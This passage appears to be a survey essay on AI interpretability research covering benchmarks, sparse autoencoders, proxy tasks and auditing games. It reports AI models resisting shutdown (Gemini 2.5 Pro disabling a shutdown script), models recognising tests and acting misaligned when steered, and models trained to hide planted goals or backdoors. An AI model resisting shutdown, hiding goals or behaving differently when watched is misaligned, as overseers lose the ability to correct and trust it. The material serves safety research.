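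Potts began in linguistics, where researchers have long worked in the open-ended way that Olah and Jermyn recommend. In 1995, Noam Chomsky called his approach a "program" rather than a theory, and linguists joke that it still hasn't become one. Potts also admits to some resentment that Anthropic's ideas always get a hearing, whereas academics mostly get one by doing well on a benchmark.

Potts concedes that benchmarks can lead people to refine old ideas instead of trying bold new ones, and proposes making benchmarks cheap and replacing them often. AxBench took a few months and very little money to build, and Potts thinks Anthropic could easily afford a new variant every week as new ideas and problems came up.

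Replacing benchmarks often would leave researchers less time to tune methods to one test, but it would make results from different years harder to compare. If companies wrote a new test for each of their own ideas, researchers would again be judging their methods on tests they designed themselves, a practice Mueller and colleagues complained about. A benchmark's creators also cannot retire it alone. Teams were still competing on AxBench's original concepts in 2026. Someone would still have to check that each new score tracked something worth knowing.

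### The rush to sparse autoencoders

Potts's main example of fashion is the enthusiasm for SAEs that followed Golden Gate Claude. In May 2024, Anthropic amplified an SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge inside its Claude model, which then mentioned the bridge in its answers whatever the question. The demonstration was memorable, but Anthropic did not compare the method with strong alternatives such as prompting the model to talk about the bridge.

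According to Potts, people treated interpretability and SAEs as the same thing until late March 2025, and some junior researchers thought SAEs were the only conceivable approach. In August 2024, Potts had publicly called the convergence on SAEs premature, because they had no record of success that would justify neglecting other methods.

Researchers who were more favorable to SAEs also remember a boom. In the abstract of *Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 workshop talk assessing the evidence, Nanda calls SAEs "a big focus" of recent work. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, a blog post by agarriga, puts the peak of the hype in 2024. SAEs have not helped agarriga's own research, but agarriga still believes in them.

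But the boom started before Golden Gate Claude. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025) traces it to a 2022 paper on superposition and the SAE papers that followed in 2022 and 2023. Google DeepMind published its Gated SAE a month before Golden Gate Claude, and OpenAI published its TopK design weeks after, too soon to have been a response. Golden Gate Claude probably sped up a movement that already had support at three leading companies.

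The field did have a benchmark. *RAVEL*, published in February 2024, tested an SAE with 16,384 features alongside other ways of separating the concepts in a Llama model. Researchers took up SAEs in large numbers anyway. A benchmark can keep researchers from following fashion only if reviewers and readers insist on its use, as they did with ImageNet.

The comparisons that changed minds took longer to appear. AxBench came out in January 2025, and the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues followed in February. Potts complains that such results carried little weight until influential insiders began to criticize SAEs, and that people then overreacted, dismissing interpretability as a whole because SAEs had turned out to be useful only for narrow purposes.

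Sharkey, who helped introduce SAEs to the field, gives a partly similar account. He thinks a crisis began in 2025, especially after a negative report by Google DeepMind researchers, which he calls "the straw that broke the camel's back". But that phrase implies there were earlier problems, so the outside comparisons may have mattered more than Potts allows. Both researchers also have their own preferred methods. Potts works on causal methods such as distributed alignment search, and Sharkey presents his own approach as a possible successor to SAEs.

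Fields with plenty of leaderboards also have sudden booms. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counted topics in 80,814 papers from five major conferences. Between 2022 and 2025, papers on diffusion models, which generate images, rose from about 128 to 2,101, and papers with a keyword mentioning language models rose from fewer than 340 to 3,720. The speed of the SAE boom is therefore weak evidence that it was a fad. Potts's better evidence is that researchers joined the boom when they had few comparisons between SAEs and simple alternatives.

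### Questions that come with a paradigm

Sharkey also disputes Olah and Jermyn's premise that interpretability has no paradigm, meaning no shared concepts, methods and standards. He argues that the field inherited one from computational neuroscience and earlier research on neural networks. Interpretability researchers look for the inputs that most excite an artificial neuron, much as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with real neurons in 1959. Interpretability researchers also switch off parts of a network for the same reason neuroscientists disable parts of a brain.

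In Sharkey's history, what counted as a worthwhile contribution changed over time. Until about 2021, when many people doubted that networks contained anything intelligible, it was enough to show that they did. After 2022, researchers could contribute by finding SAE features with a single clear meaning, or by fixing a known fault of SAEs, such as shrinkage, which set off "a flurry of work". If this is right, a shared theory can concentrate effort much as a leaderboard does, by making some problems look like the obvious next step.

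Sharkey accepts that interpretability could still count as pre-paradigmatic if one sees it as a branch of machine learning. He also lists the lack of a satisfactory definition of a feature among its unsolved problems, which supports Olah and Jermyn's point that the field's basic hypotheses are unsettled. Inheriting ideas from computational neuroscience is not entirely reassuring, because that field has made limited progress in explaining brains.

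### Guarding against self-deception

The researcher Zach Furman agrees with Olah and Jermyn that interpretability lacks a trustworthy score, but draws a different lesson. Researchers who try to make models more capable can work quickly, use weak statistics and still make progress, because a benchmark with known answers filters out their bad ideas. Furman argues that interpretability researchers who copy these habits will deceive themselves, because they have no such filter.

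Furman cites a study that applied standard neuroscience methods to the 6502, an old computer chip whose workings engineers fully understand. The methods produced plausible explanations that missed how the chip works. One of InterpBench's creators replied that this result is a reason to test interpretability methods on realistic models with known mechanisms. Furman thinks such tests are valuable but doubts any will ever be trustworthy enough to replace ordinary scientific caution. Researchers should ask where they might be wrong and what experiment would show it.

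Furman considers it a sensible default to borrow standards from mature sciences such as physics. Olah and Jermyn warn against something close to this, although they object mainly to borrowing those sciences' reliance on summary numbers.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes statistical safeguards. Its title alludes to a brain-scanning study in which a dead salmon appeared to show brain activity until the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper recommends that researchers state what they are explaining and under which assumptions, and report a range of explanations that fit the evidence instead of only the best one. For example, if two different circuits account for a behavior about equally well, researchers should report both.

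This would help guard against chance results, but it would not have caught the problem with the tanh penalty, where the features would have been hard to interpret even if the scores were perfectly accurate.

### What researchers build on

Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, studied how interpretability influences language research. They collected 185,384 papers, made up of those from two leading conferences between 2018 and 2023 and the papers that cited them or that they cited. They defined interpretability broadly, as any work whose main aim is a deeper understanding of language models, methods or systems. The number of interpretability papers at the two conferences grew from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any track that existed throughout that period.

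Other researchers used this work. A randomly chosen interpretability paper from 2023 has a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a randomly chosen machine translation paper from the same year. Most citations of interpretability papers came from outside the subfield, although this was also true of other subfields. Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people, most of whom did not work on interpretability. Of those who didn't, 60% said interpretability research gave them research ideas.

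Interpretability research had less influence on the most prominent work. Of the 50 most cited papers outside interpretability, 28 were not strongly influenced by any interpretability paper. Most respondents thought that progress in the wider field would have been slower without interpretability but still possible, and those who worked on interpretability rated its contribution lower than outsiders did.

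Mosbach and colleagues also asked what interpretability research was missing. A quarter of the answers mentioned a unified, big-picture understanding. The next most common complaints were that the research was not useful enough in practice and did not improve models, though some respondents rejected judging it by such effects, and one wrote, "It's cool! That's enough for me." A tenth of the answers mentioned the lack of agreed, reliable methods, which makes the work hard to evaluate.

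The study covers academic language research better than it covers the groups that started the SAE boom. It leaves out blog posts, machine learning conferences and the specialist BlackboxNLP workshop. Only five of the respondents were full professors.

In a position paper on explainability, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) looked at 617 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They had a language model answer 20 questions about each paper, and its answers matched theirs in 22 of 25 checks. They found that 77% of the papers proposed a new method, while only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve and 11% included a user study. No single leaderboard dominated explainability in those years, so the preference for new methods must have other causes.

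They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about how they chose a method. Eighteen mentioned that it was easy to use or well documented, 16 that it was popular, and only 10 that it had rigorous research behind it. The answers about popularity support Potts's worry about fashion. But the respondents named 40 different methods, so popularity had not led them all to the same one.

Fifteen of the 34 said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explainability shouldn't put off theory as deep learning did. Like Furman, they say that deep learning had scores to show that its methods worked, whereas explainability has no clear sign of progress. They would rather test whether an explanation helps a particular group of people with a particular task than adopt one universal benchmark, and they would check that any automated score predicts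 that benefit. They say most of their criticism doesn't apply to research that studies a model's internals purely for scientific understanding.

### Funding, careers and capabilities

Money and jobs can also influence which questions people study. *a rocket interpretability analogy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares interpretability to the American space program, which according to the post got its budget largely because its work overlapped with military needs. The post suggests that interpretability has similarly come to dominate AI alignment research because it also helps companies build more capable models.

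Several commenters disagreed. One argued that interpretability had never led to a major capabilities advance that would not have happened anyway. This commenter said the field is popular because researchers can find well-defined projects and quickly tell whether they are making progress, which is rarely possible in other alignment research. Another said the work helps people's careers because it trains them for well-paid engineering jobs and companies know how to evaluate it. A third doubted that companies hire interpretability researchers in the hope of moving them to other work. The post's author later welcomed these other explanations but mostly stood by the original claim.

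Nobody in the exchange had budget figures, but other evidence suggests that usefulness for capabilities is only part of the explanation. Potts lists improvements that came from interpretability. For example, the discovery of induction heads, which help transformers continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for a competing type of network. But the people Mosbach and colleagues surveyed thought that, of five research areas, interpretability mattered least to engineering large language models. Half of them valued it for improving what models can do, while 90% valued it for understanding models' abilities and limits.

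The explanation that the projects are well defined seems more plausible. One commenter compared the focus on interpretability to searching for lost keys under the light, an image LeCun had used in the dispute over deep learning and alchemy. If researchers choose problems because progress on them is quick and easy to show, they can neglect harder safety questions even when no leaderboard rewards them for it.

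Companies also influence the field through the tools they release. Potts estimates that retraining Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma models would cost more than $200,000 in computing. Few academic groups can spend that much, so many study the SAEs that Google chose to publish.

The field is small enough for such decisions to matter. Khanbayov and Kurban found 100 mechanistic interpretability papers, up 3.7-fold, among the 19,800 papers at the five conferences in 2025. Paper counts are also becoming a poorer measure of interest. Submissions to the field's main workshop more than doubled in the seven months before its 2026 meeting, and its chairs thought that a noticeable share resembled low-quality AI output. Although the chairs are experts, they often read an abstract three times without working out what it claimed. Without a score to check, reviewers have to rely on this kind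 of slow reading.

Some researchers think interpretability should rely less on safety to justify itself. In the 2025 essay, Potts wrote that interpretability had not come close to making AI safer. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behavior, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its training and its standing instructions. As far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's internals was involved. Potts would still invest in interpretability for the long term, expecting behavioral tests to start failing eventually. But the essay advises the field to "diversify away from AI safety", partly to win over skeptics and attract more talented people. If researchers follow that advice, they will shift effort away from safety for reasons unrelated to leaderboards.

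## Google DeepMind's turn to safety proxy tasks

Potts advised interpretability researchers to rely less on AI safety to justify their work. In 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave less priority to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and began choosing projects by how directly they related to a safety problem.

### Detecting harmful requests

The change began with a test that the team designed and published results from in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with problems as hard as detecting deception, they should already do something useful that existing tools could not easily do.

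Smith and colleagues wanted a task that had an objective score, that other people cared about, and on which SAEs might have an advantage. They chose detecting whether a user is asking a chatbot for something harmful. An ordinary probe uses every number in an activation, so it can learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples in its training data. They expected a probe limited to a few SAE features to be less prone to this, and therefore to work better on unfamiliar data.

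The researchers trained probes on Gemma 2 9B's activations for 4,046 prompts, then tested them on 1,014 similar prompts and 3,850 unfamiliar ones. To make the task harder, they wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, which are texts designed to make a model ignore its rules. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The unfamiliar prompts came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and harmless rewordings that were absent from the training data.

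The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and similar ones, and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones, where guessing would score 0.5. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. SAE probes with about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, where they were expected to outperform the ordinary probe. Finetuning the SAEs on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

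Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's copy of the activations. It scored only 0.002 lower than with the real activations on familiar test prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The copy had evidently lost information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

SAEs could not have won this test by a useful margin, because a score of 0.999 leaves almost no room for improvement. Smith and colleagues also became unsure whether even a perfect SAE should generalize better. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, and an SAE can represent an accidental pattern as easily as a meaningful one.

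SAEs had even helped the ordinary probe by exposing a flaw in the dataset. While inspecting SAE features, the researchers noticed one for question marks and realized that only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected this before the comparison, so the ordinary probe could not use questions to identify harmless examples. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar dataset flaws with simpler tools.

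### The decision to give SAEs less priority

The team thought its own result was too weak to justify a change of direction. It also considered the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, AxBench's results on steering, and work by Eoin Farrell and others on removing knowledge from models. SAEs had disappointed in all three. Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were a big advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat standard methods. AxBench, a public benchmark, therefore contributed to a decision that moved a prominent team closer to safety problems.

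The team lowered the priority of basic SAE research and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. It planned to compare models, study models trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason at length before answering. It kept SAEs as a tool for exploring puzzling behavior.

Smith and colleagues advised the people still improving SAEs to compete less on reconstruction curves and to fix known faults. They tried this on features that are active very often and hard to interpret, the same fault that had made Anthropic's tanh penalty fail. Adding a penalty that grows with the square of each feature's frequency largely removed these features. Reconstruction became slightly worse, which would have counted against the new SAEs on the old curve. When the researchers gave more weight to frequently active features, automated tests suggested that interpretability stayed the same or improved.

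### A goal, a task and the simplest method

In December 2025, Google DeepMind turned these lessons into a general method. Researchers first choose a "North Star", a goal that would help artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) turn out well. Since they cannot study future models, they then look for a proxy task on a current one. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, the task might be to suppress that behavior in a model that already shows it.

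The team considers a proxy task good if success on it would make researchers believe they were closer to the goal. Lower reconstruction error fails this test because the team cannot name a clear goal that the error tracks.

Researchers should then try the easiest methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, training a probe or steering, and invent new ones only when these fail. The team followed this advice when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. The model was working through math problems and had been warned that continuing would trigger a shutdown before it could finish. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

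The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers added that shutdown came before everything else, it always complied, so they saw no need to examine its activations. Confusion may not explain resistance in every model, since Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

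Other tasks did require a new method. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, supervised by members of the team, tried to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in every training example, without changing the data. After several ideas failed, they succeeded by removing the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training.

The team also leaves room for curiosity-driven work. It suggests that researchers explore a promising setting for about two weeks, then look for a task that tests what they found. The task can be as simple as predicting what an intervention will do. Researchers who find no such task may extend the period once.

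### Whether a proxy task is a benchmark

Google DeepMind distinguishes proxy tasks from "boring benchmarks". Its examples include uncovering a goal hidden in a model and predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behavior. More importantly, it expects researchers to treat the score as fragile evidence and change the task when it no longer tracks the research goal.

One of the team's examples shows that a ranking would miss why a result is persuasive. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando found SAE features that seemed to indicate whether a model knew anything about a person or place. Amplifying these features could make the model invent facts or refuse to answer easy questions. Google DeepMind points out that many steering vectors could change how often a model says "I don't know", so the effect alone would not be impressive. It was persuasive because Obeso and Ferrando had found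 the features without reference to refusals. A leaderboard would give the same score to a vector trained to produce the effect.

The harmful-request test had fixed data, a numerical score and a comparison between methods, so it differed from a benchmark mainly in that no community had adopted it. Smith and colleagues even saw its potential as a benchmark as an advantage, because a task on which SAEs fail can be used to measure later progress on SAEs. They noted that Farrell's test had already become part of SAEBench. Nanda, who leads the team, has also helped to produce WorkspaceBench, which has 3,356 questions for tools that translate activations into text.

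The distinction therefore depends on how people use a task, and can disappear when others start competing on that task. A team can quickly drop a private task, but not a popular leaderboard. The freedom to change tasks also makes private ones less trustworthy, because Google DeepMind allows researchers to choose the task after making a discovery, so they could pick one that the discovery is bound to do well on.

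### Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's main example comes from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report for a model released in 2025. The card describes 100 invented scenarios in which the model could have acted unethically, for example by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The model never acted unethically, but in more than 80% of the scenarios it wrote that the situation looked like a test. Its perfect score might therefore have reflected good behavior, recognition of the test, or both.

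Anthropic's researchers made steering vectors by comparing activations on pairs of short prompts. In one pair, one prompt described an AI being tested and the other described an AI talking to a real user. They subtracted these vectors from the model's activations while it worked through the scenarios. With the most effective vectors, the model less often mentioned that it was being tested, and it took misaligned actions in 8–9% of the scenarios.

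Google DeepMind concludes that the model "did in fact" show misalignment about 8% of the time, but the system card supports a weaker claim. Anthropic tried 14 vectors, ten of them SAE features, and the highest rate was 8–9%. Most of the others produced misalignment 1% to 5% of the time, or not at all. A count of eight in 100 is also compatible with an underlying rate from about 4% to 15%. Two other sets of tests showed smaller effects.

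| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions being tested | Misaligned without steering | Misaligned with steering | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

As a control, the researchers steered with ten random SAE features of the same strength as the chosen ones and saw no misaligned actions, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the increase. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behavior depended partly on recognizing tests. However, it could not rule out that some vectors also carried information about ethical behavior, in which case subtracting them would have directly made the model less ethical. Even the steered model was at least as aligned as earlier Claude models, as Transformer's *Claude Sonnet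 4.5 knows when it's being tested* emphasized.

This understanding is relevant to safety because it gives evaluators a reason to trust a perfect score less. The researchers reached it without a detailed account of how the model recognizes tests. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited the case as evidence that useful work doesn't require anything close to full understanding.

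Google DeepMind also uses the example to argue for simple methods, writing that the best vector came from a single pair of prompts and that SAEs did not beat it. The comparison wasn't fair, though, because Anthropic scaled the vectors from prompts differently from the SAE features. In longer simulated conversations, Anthropic singled out two vectors that increased several kinds of bad behavior, one from a pair of prompts and one an SAE feature for fake or suspicious content. Anthropic had also used SAEs to find that features of this kind became more active on such tests during training. The experiment suggests that steering didn't require an SAE, but not that SAEs were useless to the investigation.

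### Lindsey's final check

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic started with a question rather than a proxy task. According to Google DeepMind's essay, the researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards believing it was in real use. Lindsey prefers to follow such questions freely and finds objective tasks helpful mainly as a check at the end.

In this case, competing for a higher score would have spoiled the experiment. Given enough attempts, researchers could probably find a vector that makes almost any model misbehave, even if the vector is unrelated to tests. They could reasonably tune the steering to reduce the model's awareness of being tested, but not to change its rate of misbehavior, because that was what they were measuring. The system card describes a less strict procedure, in which the researchers informally adjusted the steering strength to "maximize observable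 effects" while keeping the model coherent, and it doesn't exclude misbehavior from those effects.

Another project, led by Christina Lu, began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers spent a month or two without a precise goal before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it. They could then test whether holding the model to that direction made it harder to jailbreak without reducing its abilities. Google DeepMind concedes that the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had started with proxy tasks like this. Under its suggested limit of two weeks and one extension, they might have stopped too early.

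The team replies that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is almost always something interesting to find. It doesn't expect most researchers to be in that position. This is a sensible reason for caution, but it means the main example of the pragmatic approach is better evidence for testing a discovery on a real problem than for choosing the test in advance.

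### Proxies that fail silently

Google DeepMind acknowledges that Goodhart's law applies to proxy tasks. A lie detector that recognizes only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should now lie, could get an excellent score and still miss strategic deception. The team recommends that researchers regularly look for such failures, try different data and replace a task that stops tracking its goal. It doesn't specify who should do this, how often, or what evidence should lead researchers to give up a task they have spent months on.

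Anthropic's alignment tests, which were proxies for how a model behaves in real use, illustrate the difficulty. The model's scores became perfect just as the tests became less informative. The researchers had an obvious warning, because the model repeatedly wrote that it was being tested. But in one scenario it didn't write this, and steering it away from recognizing tests still changed its decision. A model might therefore recognize a test without showing it in its answer, and researchers might accept the good score.

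Using several tests with different weaknesses helps, as the varying results for Sonnet 4.5 show. Having people outside the project look for failures would also help, since they have less reason to defend the task.

### Two scoreboards

Another worry is that researchers will stop trying to understand models at all. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh distinguishes two scoreboards, one for learning how a model works and one for changing a result that matters. A method can do well on either without doing well on the other. Yogesh expects the second to dominate because improvement on a task is easier to recognize. Researchers who study a model's internals would have to do extra work and still beat people who only changed the prompt, so projects that produced understanding but no better score would disappear.

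The essay's example is natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026 to translate activations into readable text. Their creators warn that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which part of the description, and that the tool might describe something that isn't there. Yogesh thinks the tool could fail on both scoreboards because it neither exposes a mechanism nor gives a monitor reliable information.

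Google DeepMind argues that a proxy task can test understanding. For example, if researchers claim that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusals, they can predict that removing it will make the model answer harmful requests, then test that prediction. Researchers who uncover a model's hidden goal have also learned something about the model. Good explanations help researchers succeed at these tasks, although a lucky guess or a shortcut may also work.

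Yogesh's example is weak evidence of a trend, since it concerns only one tool, and the tool's own creators reported its faults. But Google DeepMind's essay gives the concern some support. It argues that most of the safety-relevant insights researchers can get from today's models are about methods, because the models themselves will soon be out of date. A researcher who accepts this has little reason to finish explaining a current model once a method has worked on it.

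### Discoveries without a plan

One commenter on Google DeepMind's essay objected that important discoveries rarely start with a plan for their use. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had developed the theories. The commenter also suggested that AI research had already made this mistake when it set aside early researchers' efforts to understand thought in favor of results that were easier to measure.

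Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest, practical steps. A third pointed out that curiosity about intelligence had helped create the dangers safety researchers now face, so it is not automatically a good guide.

The Google DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants some of the field to continue with it, though its members disagree about how much to do. The team believes the field already does more of it than its value justifies, because many researchers enjoy it most. It admits that it cannot easily tell how many people are working on each approach. This is the weakest part of its argument, because whether the next researcher should be more practical depends on what the others are doing.

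### Actionable interpretability

The push for practical tests also came from universities. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging research by whether its findings change people's decisions outside interpretability. They rate work on how precisely it describes an action and how well it shows that the action helps. A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" rates low on both. One of their best examples is a study that extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

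They blame the shortage of such work partly on incentives. Reviewers accept papers on new methods without asking for an application, and may dismiss applications as mere engineering. Researchers in other areas of machine learning have to demonstrate a gain on benchmarks, whereas interpretability "lacks clear signals of success". For 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, at least one reviewer judged the work insufficiently actionable. That figure is weak evidence about the wider field, because the papers were written for a workshop on the subject and its reviewers were looking for this fault.

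Orgad and colleagues agree with Google DeepMind that comparing interpretability methods only with one another amounts to "grading on a curve". They want researchers to compare these methods with prompting and finetuning, and to check that an intervention leaves a model's other abilities intact. AxBench made those comparisons but did not include that check. Orgad and colleagues also answer part of Yogesh's complaint, because a finding that works in practice is less likely to be an artifact of the analysis.

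Google DeepMind counts progress towards safer AI as success, while Orgad and colleagues also count better performance, faster medical decisions and lower costs. They mention that some researchers consider safety the only proper goal, but deliberately choose a broader one. Their standard would give more people a reason to use interpretability, but a researcher could meet it by improving task performance alone, without learning whether a model is safe. They do not want to apply it to every project, and describe exploratory work as essential.

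### Work since the change

Much of what Google DeepMind's team has published since December 2025 follows its new approach. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) develops probes, the simple tool that had beaten SAEs. It presents a probe design that can handle long inputs and compares probes with language models that grade text. In shorter updates, the team has reported that very simple AI agents can reliably find differences in how two models behave. The team has also continued some work on SAEs. Three weeks after the essay, it released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and related tools for the Gemma 3 models.

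The approach can also delay important questions. In the essay, the team said it was extremely important to detect deception in models that reason in vectors instead of words, but thought nobody knew enough about such models to study the problem productively. Half a year later, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examined a related problem in an existing Google model, which writes by refining its text over many steps and passes vectors as well as words from one step to the next. If people cannot interpret those vectors, they cannot see much of what the model does before it answers.

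On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly sought a complete account of how networks work, but now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. The team wants to detect misaligned reasoning that models don't write down and find the causes of unwanted behavior. It will also continue some basic science.

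One of Lindsey's reasons complicates the advice to start with the simplest method, which for Google DeepMind is often reading a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models write down less of what they compute, researchers will have to examine activations to answer questions that they could once answer by reading the model's reasoning.

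## Auditing games: tests built around hidden goals

Google DeepMind wants researchers to test interpretability methods on tasks that track a safety goal. An obvious candidate is finding dangerous flaws in a model before anyone relies on the model, but nobody has a complete list of a real model's flaws to check the answers against. Auditing games avoid this problem because the organizers plant the flaw themselves.

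### Planted flaws in image classifiers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tried this on an image classifier. They altered or relabeled a small share of its training pictures to plant 12 trojans, hidden rules that make a network give a wrong answer when a particular trigger appears. For example, they relabeled some pictures containing forks as "cicada", and the network then gave that answer for 31% of pictures with a fork. Other triggers were pasted patches, such as a smiley face, or visual styles, such as wood grain.

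An earlier test, *What Do You See?* (2020), scored seven explanation methods on 36 trojaned networks. Casper and colleagues tested 16 saliency methods on pictures containing the trigger, and most struggled to beat a simple edge detector at highlighting it. Someone looking for an unknown flaw wouldn't have such pictures, so the team concentrated on tools that generate pictures from scratch to push the network towards a chosen answer. If the pictures generated for "cicada" look like forks, a person can guess that the trigger is a fork.

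In the benchmark, people saw the output of one of nine such tools and picked the trigger from eight options, with a separate group of 100 participants for each tool. Participants using the best tool chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. None of the tools worked on the style trojans. Stephen Casper, who led the work on the benchmark, also led the research that produced the three best tools.

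*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of an open challenge to beat the 49%. A team led by Jieun Yun set a new record. The organizers also asked entrants to identify four secret trojans by any means. Of the five entries, two found all four, two found three, and one found just one. Entrants still could not find the style trojans.

Both entries that found all four secret trojans compared the trojaned network with an ordinary one. Angus Nicolson's method, for example, looked for concepts that affected the trojaned network's answer but not the ordinary network's. This is a sensible way to win, but an investigator who suspects a flaw in a newly trained model may have no clean copy to compare it with.

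Casper and colleagues also warned that trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, which may make them easier to find than real bugs. They described the test as a basic sanity check and wanted researchers to move on to real problems.

### A hidden goal in a language model

Samuel Marks and colleagues applied auditing games to language models in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores replies by how much people would like them. Marks and colleagues trained a language model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also exploited flaws described only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general goal of pleasing reward models. Further training taught it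 to conceal this goal.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only converse with it, did not. The successful teams' techniques included searching the training data and trying to provoke the model into revealing its goal. They also inspected which sparse autoencoder (SAE) features became active, as Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Model Organism Lottery*.

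The result is good evidence that an investigation with full access can find a concealed goal, but it doesn't show how much SAEs contributed, because every team that could use SAEs could also search the training data. An SAE feature might point an investigator towards reward models, but the documents described the flaws in plain language, so a well-chosen search could find them without an SAE. Searching the training data is realistic for developers, who have their own, but it would be less useful against a goal that arose during training without any document describing it.

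### AuditBench

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with an AI investigator that can start afresh each time. The benchmark has 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, covering 14 hidden behaviors. One version favors Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

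Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behavior by training models either on chat transcripts that demonstrate it or on invented documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess to the behavior, also in two ways. The tougher method both rewarded evasive replies and penalized confessions.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the model. Sheshadri and colleagues gave it one other tool at a time, ran it 16 times on each model, and asked for ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeds if any guess is right. Black-box tools use only the model's inputs and outputs, while white-box tools use its activations.

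| Additional tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The investigator can only chat | 35.5% |
| Text completion, in bulk | The model continues many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| User sampling, in bulk | The model writes what a user might say next | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, in bulk | The investigator supplies the first words of many replies | 51.6% |
| Petri summaries | An automated tester reports on earlier conversations | 30.9% |
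| Honesty steering | A vector pushes the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three bulk tools, another language model writes up to 100 prompts at once. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

The five white-box tools were two kinds of steering, SAEs, the logit lens (which converts activations in a middle layer into predicted words) and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations). On the easiest models, which had the document training and the milder training against confession, these tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat. Honesty steering did 11 points worse than chat on these models, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. On the models with the tougher training against confession, the white-box tools did about 4 points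 worse than chat on average.

SAEs gave little benefit overall but helped in some cases. One model was skeptical of AI regulation, and the investigator discovered this in only one of 16 runs by chatting alone. With SAEs, the investigator saw features about regulation and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two bulk tools. Another model cheated on programming problems, and its SAE features pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator did not follow this clue.

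The comparison favored the black-box tools because the investigator could pursue a suspicion by giving the bulk tools a hint. The SAE, logit lens and activation oracle tools accepted no input and always returned results from the same 50 general prompts. If a behavior appears only in conversations about a particular law, those prompts may not activate anything related to it. AuditBench shows that these white-box tools lost to well-designed prompting, but a tool that let the investigator choose what to examine might have done better.

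### What the success rate rewards

Some of the winning tools benefited from how the behaviors had been planted. On models trained with documents and the milder training against confession, bulk text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs, probably because continuing raw text resembles that training. Sheshadri and colleagues found that text completion's advantage largely disappeared on models trained with transcripts and the tougher training against confession. User sampling exposed the favoritism towards Anthropic's researchers because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked there, much like those in its training data.

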